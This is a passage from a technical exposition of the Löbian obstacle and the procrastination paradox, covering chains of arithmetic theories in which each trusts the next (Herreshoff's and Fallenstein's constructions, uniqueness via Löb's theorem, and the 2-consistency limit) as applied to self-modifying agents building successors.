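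Giving the successor a stronger theory doesn't help either. Let T and T′ be computably axiomatized theories that extend PA, and suppose T has the trust schema for T′.

- If T′ proves φ, then T can check the proof, so T proves "T′ proves φ". The schema then gives φ. So T proves everything that T′ proves.
- One of the axioms in the schema is "if T′ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so T proves Con(T′). If T′ is consistent, it does not prove Con(T′).

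T is therefore strictly stronger than any consistent theory that it trusts. Each successor has to reason in a weaker theory than its parent.

A related result is about theories that include their own truth as an axiom schema. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, adds to the language of arithmetic a symbol that means "this theory implies φ". A theory is true, in his sense, if its axioms hold when the numbers are the ordinary ones and the symbol applies to exactly the sentences that the theory implies. A theory is untrue if it contains some mild axioms, the schema "if this theory implies φ, then φ" for each φ, and a statement of which program lists its theorems. Alexander describes the underlying fact about idealised knowing machines as well known, and credits Lucas, Benacerraf, Reinhardt, Penrose and Putnam with versions of it.

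A Gödel sentence shows why this happens. Let e be the program that the theory T identifies as its own, and let G be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "e does not list G". Within T, if e lists G, then T implies G, so G is true, so e does not list G. T therefore proves that e does not list G, and hence proves G. T is untrue whether or not e is really its program. If it is, then e lists G, and a finite run of e verifies this within T, so T is inconsistent. If it is not, then T's statement about its program is false.

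Alexander had shown earlier that a true theory can state its own program if it doesn't also have to state its own truth. Carlson, proving a conjecture of Reinhardt's, showed that a true theory can state both its own truth and that some program lists its theorems, as long as it does not state which program. Carlson's result is little help to an agent that wants to build a copy of itself, because the agent would have to recognise the copy's program as its own before it could apply what it knows about its own truth.

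Another response is to drop the requirement that agents act only on proofs. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that any such agents tile. Their paper sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

### Finite towers

A theory can trust a weaker one, and a chain that starts with a strong enough theory can continue for several generations. Let L₀ be PA, and let Lₖ₊₁ be PA plus the trust schema for Lₖ. Every level is sound by induction. L₀ is sound because the axioms of PA are true. If Lₖ is sound, then everything it proves is true, so the new axioms of Lₖ₊₁ are true as well.

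An agent that reasons in L₁₀₀ can build a successor that reasons in L₉₉, and that successor can build one that reasons in L₉₈. After a hundred generations the line reaches an agent that reasons in PA. That agent can still act on its own proofs, but it has no trust axioms and can't approve a successor that uses PA. The designer of the first agent has to choose the number of generations in advance.

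We can postpone this choice but not avoid it. Let L_ω be PA plus the trust schemas for all of the levels L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on. An agent that reasons in L_ω can build a successor at any finite level, such as L₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but it has to pick the level when it builds the successor, and the levels decrease from there. We can add more levels above L_ω, numbered by the transfinite ordinals, which continue counting past the finite numbers. Every line of successors still ends, because any decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

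Alexander's results also cover theories arranged in a partial order rather than a single line. Given a partial order that a program can list and in which every descent is finite, he constructs true theories, each of which includes the statement that all the theories below it are true. Each theory can also include statements identifying, for every theory in the family including itself, the program that lists that theory's theorems. In a second construction, each theory also includes the statement that it is true itself, but it identifies specific programs only for the theories below it.

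### A chain with no lowest theory

To allow endless generations of agents, we could use a tower of theories with no bottom. Let each Tₙ be PA plus the trust schema for Tₙ₊₁, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. An agent reasoning in T₀ would build a successor reasoning in T₁, which would build one reasoning in T₂, without end. MIRI's researchers nicknamed such a chain a "waterfall".

The idea is older than the work on agents. Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, studied theories in which T₀ has a reflection principle for T₁, T₁ has one for T₂, and so on. Logicians had mostly studied upward hierarchies, such as the transfinite progressions of theories in a 1962 paper by Feferman, in which each new theory adds a reflection principle for a theory that we already have. Visser compared building upward hierarchies to reflecting again and again in idealised time. Descending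 hierarchies, he wrote, "rest on presumption", because each theory relies on the next, without end. He studied these "thoroughly ungrounded" theories because he wanted an example of provability statements that rest on nothing.

A single program can define the whole chain, even though the axioms of T₀ mention T₁, whose axioms mention T₂, and so on. Given n, the program lists the axioms of PA and then the trust axioms of Tₙ, in which "Tₙ₊₁ proves φ" is written as "φ follows from the axioms that this same program lists when given n + 1". The program must therefore contain a description of itself, which a method like the diagonal lemma provides. The definition is not circular, because the axioms are only strings of symbols, and the program can print them without first working out what any of the theories prove.

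The chain exists, but all its theories are inconsistent. To derive a contradiction, let A be the sentence "for every n, Tₙ is inconsistent".

1. Reason in PA, and assume that PA proves A.
2. Every Tₙ extends PA, so Tₙ proves A too. In particular, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, or in other words that Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1.
3. Tₙ has the trust axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". So Tₙ proves 0 = 1.
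4. This holds for every n, so A is true. PA has now proved "if PA proves A, then A".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A. PA is sound, so every theory in the chain is inconsistent.

The argument fails at step 3 for a finite tower because the lowest theory has no trust axiom. Step 3 uses the schema only for the sentence 0 = 1, so the same argument shows that the theories are inconsistent in any chain where PA can prove that each theory proves the next one consistent.

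### Whether the equations determine the theories

The program gives one chain that fits the description. Will Sawin, with some contributions from Benja Fallenstein, proved at a MIRI workshop in December 2013 that there is not another, consistent chain that also fits it. Stiennon wrote up the proof in *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*.

In the theorem, the description is a system of equations, one for each n, that give the axioms of Tₙ in terms of what the other theories prove. A program must be able to list these axioms. A solution is a family of theories for which PA proves that all the equations hold.

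**Uniqueness.** If U₀, U₁, U₂, … and V₀, V₁, V₂, … are solutions of the same equations, then for every n, Uₙ and Vₙ prove the same sentences.

Let E be the sentence "for every n, Uₙ and Vₙ prove the same sentences".

1. Reason in PA, and assume that PA proves E. Then every Uₙ proves E, since it extends PA.
2. So Uₙ proves that "Uₘ proves φ" is equivalent to "Vₘ proves φ", for all m and φ. By putting one phrase in place of the other, Uₙ can turn each of its own axioms into the corresponding axiom of Vₙ. So Uₙ proves all the axioms of Vₙ.
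3. In the same way, Vₙ proves all the axioms of Uₙ. So E holds, and PA has proved "if PA proves E, then E".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves E, and E is true because PA is sound.

If the theories referred to each other only in a well-founded order, as in the finite towers, ordinary induction would prove uniqueness without Löb's theorem. Stiennon finds it interesting that the result holds "just as well" for a chain that never reaches a bottom.

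The theorem gives a second proof that the plain chain is inconsistent. If every theory in the family has the axiom 0 = 1, then each one proves everything. PA proves this, so in PA the trust axiom "if the next theory proves φ, then φ" is equivalent to φ. The trust schema therefore implies every sentence, so this inconsistent family satisfies the equations. By the theorem, it is the only solution.

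Löb's theorem also follows from uniqueness. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". We can list this sentence among the axioms of T and read the list as an equation for T. T + φ also solves the equation, because it proves φ and PA can verify that it does. So T and T + φ are the same theory, and T proves φ.

### Herreshoff's repair

Herreshoff weakened the axioms of the plain chain so that the collapse no longer happens, while each theory still trusts the next. The repair uses ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice), but any strong theory that mathematicians have good reason to think consistent would work.

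In Herreshoff's chain, Tₙ is PA plus, for each φ, the axiom "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF and Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ".

The number 5 does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, and PA proves this because a program can check it. T₅ therefore proves the full trust schema for T₆, without the condition in its axioms. If ZF is consistent, the same holds for every ordinary n. An agent that reasons in T₀ can then build a successor that reasons in T₁, and so on forever, because the agent in each generation has to check only one number.

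The derivation of A fails at step 3, which needs PA to prove the single statement that Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ for every n. PA proves "n does not code a contradiction in ZF" for each ordinary n, but it doesn't prove that it can do so for every n. Similarly, PA proves each instance of Goodstein's theorem but not the general statement. Fallenstein makes the same point about a related chain, where T₀ would be inconsistent if PA proved the general statement.

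The uniqueness theorem also has to allow Herreshoff's chain, so an inconsistent family cannot be a solution, since it would again be the only one. If ZF is consistent, the family of theories with the axiom 0 = 1 satisfies Herreshoff's equation at every ordinary n. But PA cannot prove this, so the family does not count as a solution. This is why a solution has to satisfy the equations provably and not only in fact.

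### The proof that Herreshoff's chain is consistent

The proof below, for Herreshoff's chain, assumes that ZF is consistent, but in its first half we reason inside ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Fallenstein gives a variation for the related chain, using ZFC instead.

1. Work in ZF, and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Then some number codes a contradiction in ZF. Let n be the first.
2. PA can check that n codes a contradiction. Every trust axiom of Tₙ begins "if n does not code a contradiction in ZF", so PA already proves all of them. Tₙ therefore proves the same sentences as PA.
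3. No number below n codes a contradiction, and PA can check that too. So Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA plus the full trust schema for PA, which is L₁ in the finite tower. Tₙ₋₂ is equivalent to L₂, and so on up to T₀, which is equivalent to Lₙ.
4. ZF can define truth for arithmetical sentences, because it can describe the set of ordinary numbers. So it can carry out the argument that every level of the finite tower is sound. Since Lₙ is sound, T₀ is consistent.
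5. ZF has now proved "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". This is the same as "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".
6. Now step outside ZF, and suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. This is a true Σ1 claim, so ZF proves it. By step 5, ZF then proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem ZF is inconsistent.

So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is consistent, and so are the other theories in the chain. If Tₙ₊₁ proved 0 = 1, then Tₙ would prove that Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1, and so would prove 0 = 1 by the trust schema. Repeating this argument up the chain would make T₀ inconsistent.

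### What Herreshoff's chain proves about ZF

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the theories in this chain prove that ZF is inconsistent. This follows from the argument that showed the plain chain to be inconsistent.

1. One trust axiom of Tₙ is "if n does not code a contradiction in ZF, then, if Tₙ₊₁ proves not-C, not-C".
2. Add C to Tₙ. C says that no number codes a contradiction in ZF, so it takes care of the condition. Since C is now an axiom, Tₙ + C proves that Tₙ₊₁ does not prove not-C. This means that Tₙ + C proves that Tₙ₊₁ + C is consistent.
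3. PA can carry out step 2 for every n at once, because the single axiom C covers all the numbers.
4. So the theories T₀ + C, T₁ + C, T₂ + C and so on form a chain in which each proves the next consistent, and PA proves this general fact. All of them are inconsistent, by the same use of Löb's theorem as for the plain chain.
5. Since Tₙ + C is inconsistent, Tₙ proves not-C.

If ZF is consistent, every theory in Herreshoff's chain is therefore consistent but unsound, as Fallenstein also says. Like S, which is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the theories are omega-inconsistent, because each proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZF, although PA proves of each ordinary number that it does not.

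The models of T₀ show how the trust can continue forever without a contradiction. In any model of T₀, the first number that codes a contradiction in ZF is a nonstandard number d. Within the model, T_d is just PA, T_{d−1} is PA plus the trust schema for PA, and so on up to T₀, at the top of a tower with d levels. The tower is finite in the model's sense, and its lowest theory, PA, has no trust schema. But d is larger than every standard number, so an agent that starts at T₀ and builds one successor after another would never reach T_d.

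The condition in the axioms can mention T₀ itself instead of ZF. Fallenstein observes this about the related chain, and the same change works for Herreshoff's chain. The axioms of Tₙ then begin "if n does not code a contradiction in T₀". To prove that this chain is consistent, suppose that T₀ is inconsistent, and let n be the first number that codes a contradiction in it. By steps 2 and 3 of the consistency proof, T₀ is equivalent to Lₙ, which is sound, so T₀ is consistent, contrary to the assumption. This version does not rely on the consistency of ZF, but T₀ now falsely proves its own inconsistency, as S does.

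Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox*, another note from the December 2013 workshop, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that every infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the next one sound has only nonstandard models, so no other repair of this kind can do better. Alexander's results show that the theorem depends on how the sequence is given. He proved that some partial orders with infinite descents have true families of theories, in which each theory states that all those below it are true. His proof does not construct an example. If there were no such orders, arithmetic with a truth predicate for arithmetic could define which listable partial orders have only finite descents, and that property is too complex to define this way. When Alexander adds to the language a predicate for the ordinals that programs can describe, along with some basic facts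 about them, no order with an infinite descent has such a family.

No program can list the theories along one of these infinite descents, because the theorem that Yudkowsky reports rules out such a list. An agent whose program built successors along the descent without outside information would be listing those theories. So Alexander's families do not give such an agent an endless line of successors.

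## The button that is pressed only at a nonstandard time

Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong proved that no program can list an endless chain of sound theories in which each trusts the next. Their proof uses a story about agents and a button, which also shows what the false theorems in such a chain are about. Yudkowsky calls the story the procrastination paradox in his note, and MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) announced it among the results of the December workshop.

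Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* describes a single agent that wants a certain button to get pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it with the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will still get pressed eventually. It concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so doing nothing now is fine. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button. The name "procrastination paradox" comes from the analogy with a person who always plans to do a piece of work later.

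### The rule for the agents

To turn the story into arithmetic, let there be an agent for each number 0, 1, 2 and so on. Agent n acts at step n, reasons in a theory Tₙ that extends PA, and then hands over to agent n + 1. We write Press(n) for "agent n presses the button" and Later(n) for "some agent after agent n presses the button". The agents follow this rule:

Press(n) if and only if Tₙ does not prove Later(n).

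An agent therefore waits when it has a proof that a later agent will press, and otherwise presses the button itself. This rule is self-referential, because Later(n) is about agents whose behaviour depends on proofs about Later. A version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with a variable gives a formula Press(x) for which PA proves that the rule holds for every number x.

What the agents do depends on how much each agent's theory proves about the soundness of the next agent's theory. If every agent reasons in ZFC, and ZFC is consistent, agent 0 presses at once because ZFC does not prove Later(0). If ZFC were inconsistent, it would prove Later(n) for every n, and no agent would press. ZFC can prove this, so it also proves that if any agent presses, ZFC is consistent. A ZFC proof of Later(0) would therefore give a ZFC proof that ZFC is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

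Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox because it stops an agent that uses ZFC from relying on its successor's proofs, so the button gets pressed. They add that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

In a finite tower of theories, the agents wait as long as they can. Suppose agent 0 reasons in L₁₀₀, agent 1 in L₉₉, and so on down to agent 100, which reasons in PA and has no successor.

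- Agent 100 presses. PA proves that no agent comes after agent 100, so PA refutes Later(100) and, being consistent, does not prove it.
- Agent 99 reasons in L₁, which trusts PA. If agent 100 waited, PA would have proved that a later agent presses, and so a later agent would press. But there is no later agent, so L₁ proves that agent 100 presses, and agent 99 waits.
- Agent 98 reasons in L₂, which trusts L₁. Either agent 99 presses, or L₁ proves that a later agent presses, in which case a later agent does. So agent 98 waits too.

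Every earlier agent can reason in the same way as agent 98, so all hundred agents wait except the last, which presses. All the theories are sound, and each waiting agent is right that a later one will press. Agent 98's reasoning does not use the number of agents that come after it, so an agent in an endless chain can reason in the same way.

### The theorem and its proof

**Procrastination theorem.** Let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be theories that a program can list, each of which extends PA and has the trust schema for the next. Then every Tₙ is unsound.

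1. Choose any n and reason in Tₙ. By the rule, either agent n + 1 presses, or Tₙ₊₁ proves Later(n + 1).
2. If agent n + 1 presses, then an agent after agent n presses, so Later(n) holds.
3. If Tₙ₊₁ proves Later(n + 1), then Later(n + 1) holds by the trust schema. Some agent after agent n + 1 presses, and that agent also comes after agent n, so Later(n) holds.
4. Later(n) holds in both cases, so Tₙ proves Later(n).
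5. Now step outside the theories. Step 4 holds for every n, so every agent has a proof that a later agent will press. By the rule, every agent waits.
6. No agent ever presses, so Later(n) is false for every n. Every Tₙ has proved a false sentence.

The proof uses trust only in step 3, where it needs the axiom for just one sentence in each theory. To avoid the problem by trusting its successor about everything except this sentence, an agent would have to give up trust in the kind of claim it most wanted to rely on, that the successor's line will achieve the goal.

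The agents' reasoning resembles a proof by induction without a base case. It shows that agent n's confidence is justified if agent n + 1's is. In the finite tower, agent 100 supplies the base case, but in the endless chain no agent does. A deadline would restore it. Suppose the agents want the button pressed by step 100, and each waits only if it has proved that a later agent will press it by then. Agent 100 could wait only if T₁₀₀ proved that some agent presses after step 100 and no later than step 100. PA refutes this, so some agent presses in time as long as T₁₀₀ is consistent.

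Fallenstein and Soares also put the argument in terms of expected utility. Their agent has a fallback action, and takes a different one only if an untrusted component called the suggester supplies a proof that it has at least as much expected utility. For the button, the fallback action is to press, which has utility 1. The utility of waiting is the utility of whatever the agent does at the next step, when it will either press, for a utility of 1, or have a proof that its action has utility at least 1. If the agent can trust that proof, waiting also has utility at least 1, so the suggester can justify waiting at every step.

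The equation for the utility of waiting does not expose the mistake. If the agent waits at every step, the equation requires only that waiting now be worth as much as waiting at the next step, which is true whether waiting is worth 1 or 0. Waiting is worth 0 only because the utility was supposed to come from an actual press, and this agent never presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the paradox does not depend on formal proofs, since the informal argument requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning enough. They report that the paradox arises in almost the same form in a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which replaces proofs with probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle.

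### Assumptions about the chain and the search

The sentence Later(n) is about infinitely many agents, each with its own theory, so writing it in arithmetic requires a single formula that defines which theory belongs to which agent. A program that lists the theories gives such a formula. The program also lets us compute the axioms of Tₙ₊₁ inside Tₙ, so "Tₙ₊₁ proves" means the same thing in the rule and in the trust schema.

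The theorem still holds if a formula defines the list but no program can produce it, provided that the trust schema allows a variable, as in "for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x)". Tₙ may then be unable to prove which theory comes next, but the facts about which theory belongs to which agent all lie below some fixed level of the arithmetical hierarchy. A formula of arithmetic can define truth up to any fixed level, so we can add every true sentence up to a high enough level to every theory in the chain. If the original theories were sound, the enlarged ones would be sound, and each would still trust the next because of the variable in the schema. Steps 1 to 6 then apply to the enlarged theories and show that the original ones are unsound.

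The proof does not apply to a list of theories that no formula of arithmetic defines. This exception does not help an agent that has to build its successors, because its program and theirs would together list their theories.

The rule also assumes that the agents can search through all proofs. An agent that tried this would press only after checking infinitely many numbers without finding a proof, so it would never press. A practical agent has to stop searching at some point. Let agent n check the numbers up to a computable limit b(n) and press if none of them codes a proof of Later(n) in Tₙ.

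Steps 1 to 4 still work, because a proof that agent n + 1 finds below its limit is still a proof in Tₙ₊₁. In step 5, Tₙ's proof of Later(n) must have a code below b(n). This proof has the same form for every n, and it refers to the limits by their definition without calculating them. A short definition can describe a very fast-growing function, so we can choose limits large enough for all the proofs.

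The limit changes the complexity of the false theorem:

- If the agents search all proofs, Press(k) is the Π1 claim that no number codes a proof of Later(k) in Tₖ. Later(n) states that some k after n has this property, which is a Σ2 claim.
- If the search has a limit, a program can test whether agent k presses by running its search. Later(n) is then a Σ1 claim.

The limited agents therefore give a stronger result, since every theory in the chain proves a false Σ1 claim and so is not even 1-consistent. S also proves a false Σ1 claim about the house alarm, whereas the Friedman–Sheard theory of truth proves no false Σ1 claims, although it too is omega-inconsistent.

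A proof about real machines would need the further premise that agent n + 1 will exist and follow the rule. In the arithmetical version this is true by definition. If Tₙ can't prove that there will be no power cut before the handover, step 1 fails, and agent n presses the button itself unless Tₙ proves Later(n) some other way.

T₀, at the top of the chain, also contains every later theory, including its false theorems, because a theory proves everything that a theory it trusts proves. So for each ordinary step n, T₀ proves that some agent presses after step n.

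The weaker theories in the chain are useful even though T₀ contains them all, because an agent that reasons in T₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₁ but not one that reasons in T₀. Always preferring the stronger theory would also leave an agent with no theory to use, since adding Con(T) to any consistent theory T gives a stronger one.

### Every model has a press at a nonstandard time

For each ordinary number k, Tₖ proves Later(k) by step 4. That Tₖ proves it is a true Σ1 claim, so PA proves that Tₖ proves Later(k). By the rule, PA then proves that agent k waits. All the theories in the chain extend PA, so each of them proves

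- "some agent presses the button", and
- "agent 0 does not press", "agent 1 does not press", "agent 2 does not press" and so on, for every ordinary number.

Each theory is therefore omega-inconsistent. This result does not depend on any special feature of Herreshoff's axioms, so it holds for every chain that meets the theorem's conditions.

Suppose now that T₀ is consistent. Then it has a model M in which some agent presses the button. As with the first alarm in a model of S, the first press in M comes at some nonstandard step c, because PA rules out a press at each ordinary step. At every ordinary step in M, the agents wait, as the real agents would.

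T₀ is consistent only because it has nonstandard models. Like every unsound theory that extends PA, it becomes inconsistent if we add the omega-rule, and it has no model if we add the second-order induction axiom.

Agent c presses in M, so by the rule it is true in M that T_c does not prove Later(c). But PA proves that steps 1 to 4 work for every n at which Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁. If T_c trusted T_{c+1} in M, then T_c would prove Later(c) there, and agent c would wait. So in M, T_c does not trust T_{c+1}. Every model of T₀ must have a step where this trust fails, although Tₙ does trust Tₙ₊₁ for every ordinary n.

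A chain in which PA proves that the trust never breaks rules this out, and a short proof using the button agents shows that such a chain is inconsistent.

1. PA proves the general statement that, for every n, Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁. So PA also proves that, for every n, Tₙ proves Later(n).
2. By the rule, PA proves that no agent ever presses.
3. T₀ extends PA, so it proves that no agent ever presses. It also proves Later(0), so it is inconsistent.

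The same argument works from any later point in the chain, so all the theories are inconsistent. The earlier proof that the plain chain is inconsistent used Löb's theorem. This one doesn't use it, because the definition of Press, which comes from the diagonal lemma, already contains the necessary self-reference.

The rule would be contradictory on its own if the agents responded to truth instead of proof. Agent n would then press exactly when no later agent presses. If some agent k pressed, no agent after it would press. But then no agent after k + 1 would press, so agent k + 1 would have to press. So no agent could press, and then agent 0 would have to. This is Yablo's paradox, which the philosopher Stephen Yablo stated for an infinite list of sentences, each of which states that all the later ones are untrue. The button agents avoid the contradiction because a theory can prove Later(n)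 when Later(n) is false.

### The first press in Herreshoff's chain

In Herreshoff's chain, Tₙ is PA plus the axioms "if n does not code a contradiction in ZF and Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". These axioms therefore provide no trust in Tₙ₊₁ when n codes a contradiction in ZF, which is enough to work out exactly which agents press the button. The derivation below starts from the definitions of the chain and the rule, not from a published source, and uses the version of the rule in which the agents search all proofs.

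**Which agents press.** If PA is consistent, agent n presses if and only if n codes a contradiction in ZF.

1. Suppose that n does not code a contradiction in ZF. PA can check this, so Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ without any condition. By steps 1 to 4 of the theorem, Tₙ proves Later(n), and agent n waits.
2. Suppose that n does code a contradiction in ZF. Then, as in the consistency proof for the chain, Tₙ proves the same sentences as PA.
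3. PA proves that if any agent presses, PA is consistent. The reason is that if PA were inconsistent, every theory in the chain would be too. Every Tₖ would then prove Later(k), and every agent would wait.
4. So if PA proved Later(n), it would prove Con(PA), and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, PA does not prove Later(n), and by step 2 neither does Tₙ. So agent n presses.

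The agents are in effect searching for a contradiction in ZF, one number at a time. If ZF is consistent, no agent ever presses the button. If ZF were inconsistent, the first agent whose number codes a contradiction would press it at a standard time, and the agents before it would have been right to wait.

PA can carry out the derivation with Con(PA) as a hypothesis. T₀ trusts T₁, which extends PA, so T₀ proves Con(PA) and therefore proves that agent n presses exactly when n codes a contradiction in ZF. T₀ also proves that some agent presses, so it proves that ZF is inconsistent. This is a second way to reach the false theorem that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found.

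Let M be a model of T₀, and let d be the first number in M that codes a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, d is nonstandard. Everything that T₀ proves holds in M, including the result about which agents press. So every agent before d waits, including those at nonstandard steps, and agent d is the first to press.

Within M, the theories from T₀ to T_d form a tower that ends in PA, so the agents from 0 to d behave like the 101 agents in the finite tower, except that the tower now has a nonstandard length. Each agent before agent d is right, in M, that a later one will press. Agent d is not the last to press in M, since we can repeat the last line of the proof coded by d to make longer proofs of a contradiction, and the agents whose numbers code these longer proofs press too.

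With a limited search, the agents before d in M still find the proofs they need and wait. M also satisfies Later(0), so some agent presses the button. The derivation above does not show whether agent d or a later agent presses first, but either way the first press is at a nonstandard time.

The assumption that ZF is consistent is not essential. In the other version of the chain, the axioms of Tₙ begin "if n does not code a contradiction in T₀", and the same derivation shows that agent n presses exactly when n codes a contradiction in T₀. That version of T₀ is consistent, so no agent presses. T₀ proves that a later agent will press and that this can happen only if T₀ is inconsistent. Agent 0 could derive both theorems before deciding, and under the rule it would still wait.

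## How much trust a chain of sound theories can carry

The procrastination theorem implies that no program can list an endless chain of sound theories in which each has the full trust schema for the next. But an agent may not need the full schema. If its goal is that the pipes never freeze, it only has to trust its successor's proofs about goals of that kind. So a sound chain might still be possible if each theory trusts the next only about some claims.

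### Fallenstein's chain

At the December 2013 workshop, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found a sound chain by weakening what each theory claims about the next. In Fallenstein's write-up, Tₙ is PA plus one axiom:

"If n does not code a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent."

The condition is the same as in Herreshoff's chain, with ZFC in place of ZF, and PA can check it for each ordinary n. So if ZFC is consistent, every Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). Haim Gaifman had earlier asked whether a program could list consistent theories that each prove the next one consistent, and Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay had independently shown that it could.

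The consistency proof for Herreshoff's chain carries over with one change. We work in ZFC and suppose that n is the first number that codes a contradiction in ZFC. The new axiom of Tₙ is then true because its condition is false, so Tₙ is sound and therefore consistent. This makes the new axiom of Tₙ₋₁ true, and so on back to T₀. The rest of the proof is the same, so if ZFC is consistent, every Tₙ is consistent.

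Every Tₙ is also sound, because the only axiom it adds to PA states at most that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which is true. This argument fails for Herreshoff's chain, because its axioms state that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, and they can be false even if Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

### Trust in Π1 claims

Consistency is enough for trust in Π1 claims, because PA can formalize the argument that a consistent theory extending PA proves no false Π1 claim. Since Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), it also proves "for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x)" for each Π1 formula φ(x).

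An agent can use this whenever its goal G is a Π1 claim. If a program can test whether the agent takes action b, then b → G is also Π1, and the agent can rely on its successor's proof of it. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world". This goal is Π1 if a program can check whether the world has been destroyed before a given time t, which requires the world to be computable and to do only a limited amount of computation before t. The goal that the pipes never freeze is Π1 under the same conditions. A line of agents with this goal can go on forever, and all their theories are sound.

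The theories get weaker along the chain. The axiom that Tₙ₊₁ adds to PA is a Π1 claim, so Tₙ proves it and everything else that Tₙ₊₁ proves. Tₙ also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ does not. But Fallenstein notes that the loss is small by one common measure, the proof-theoretic ordinal, which roughly describes how much transfinite induction a theory can justify. This ordinal never increases along the chain, and a strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so the ordinal eventually stops changing. Fallenstein conjectured, but had not checked, that all the theories have the same ordinal as PA.

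Fallenstein's theories do not prove each other 1-consistent, meaning that they do not prove that each other's Σ1 theorems are true. Each Tₙ is PA plus a single Π1 axiom, π. Suppose Tₙ could prove that Tₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent. Then it would also prove that PA is 1-consistent. But if PA + π were inconsistent, PA would prove the Σ1 sentence "not π", which is false according to Tₙ. So Tₙ would prove the consistency of PA + π, which is Tₙ itself, and by Gödel's second theorem Tₙ would be inconsistent.

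### The button in Fallenstein's chain

Suppose the button agents reason in Fallenstein's theories. Agent n waits if Tₙ proves Later(n), the claim that some later agent presses the button, and otherwise presses it. Tₙ can still prove that either agent n + 1 presses or Tₙ₊₁ proves Later(n + 1). In the second case, the procrastination argument infers Later(n + 1), but Tₙ can no longer make that inference. Later(n + 1) is a Σ1 claim if the agents' searches have a limit, and a Σ2 claim if they don't. In that case, Con(Tₙ₊₁) implies only that Tₙ₊₁ does not refute Later(n + 1). As far as Tₙ can prove, Tₙ₊₁ might be like S, which is consistent but proves that a silent alarm will sound.

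Infinitely many agents press the button. If agent n waits, Tₙ has proved Later(n), and since Tₙ is sound, a later agent presses. So at least one agent presses. No agent can be the last to press, because the next agent would then have waited after its theory proved a false theorem, which a sound theory cannot do.

Fallenstein's chain therefore suits an agent that wants something never to happen, but not one that wants something to happen eventually. Adding a deadline to the second agent's goal solves the problem here too, because "someone presses the button by step 100" is a Π1 claim.

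Another approach, called parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same sound theory. Let P be PA with a new symbol K, which stands for an unspecified number, and with the axiom "if K > 0 and P proves φ(K), then φ(K − 1)" for each formula φ. The theorems of P are true whatever ordinary number K stands for. If K is 0, the new axioms hold because K > 0 is false. If all the theorems are true when K is k, then φ(k) is true for every theorem φ(K), so the new axioms are true when K is k + 1. Suppose that an agent wants the alarm to stay silent for the next K steps, and that its successor has proved the same thing about the K steps after the handover. The agent can infer silence for only K − 1 of those steps, but its own step brings the total to K, so it can approve the successor. Within P, however, the guarantee covers only an unspecified number of steps, which falls by one at each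 succession. P cannot prove that K is above 0, because its theorems are all true when K is 0.

### The limit at 2-consistency

Logicians came to the same question from another direction. Walsh (2021), in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories*, describes the puzzling observation that the theories mathematicians actually use, from weak fragments of arithmetic to strong extensions of ZFC, seem to form a single line with no infinite descending sequence when ordered by consistency strength. Artificial theories such as Fallenstein's do form such sequences. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis*, looked for a relation stronger than "proves the consistency of" that would rule them out.

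A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false Σ2 claim, or equivalently if it is consistent with every true Π2 claim.

Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories extending PA in which each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent.

They prove this for theories that extend an arithmetic much weaker than PA. Let D be the sentence "some program lists a sequence of this kind". The idea is to show that PA + D proves its own consistency.

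1. Work in PA + D. Take a program that lists such a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and change it so that it leaves out T₀ and starts with T₁.
2. Let F be the claim that the new program lists an infinite sequence of theories extending PA in which each proves the next 2-consistent. F is true. It is a Π2 claim, since it states that for every n there are proofs with certain checkable properties.
3. T₀ is 2-consistent, so T₀ + F is consistent.
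4. T₀ proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. With F, this implies that the new program lists a sequence of the required kind. So T₀ + F proves D.
5. T₀ extends PA, so PA + D is consistent.

PA + D has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, so PA refutes D, and D is false.

The button agents give another proof. If each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is 2-consistent, then Tₙ proves that every Σ2 theorem of Tₙ₊₁ is true. When the agents search through all proofs, Later(n + 1) is a Σ2 claim, so this is enough for the procrastination argument. Every Tₙ then proves Later(n), all the agents wait, and every theory in the chain proves a false Σ2 claim.

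### What holds for 1-consistency

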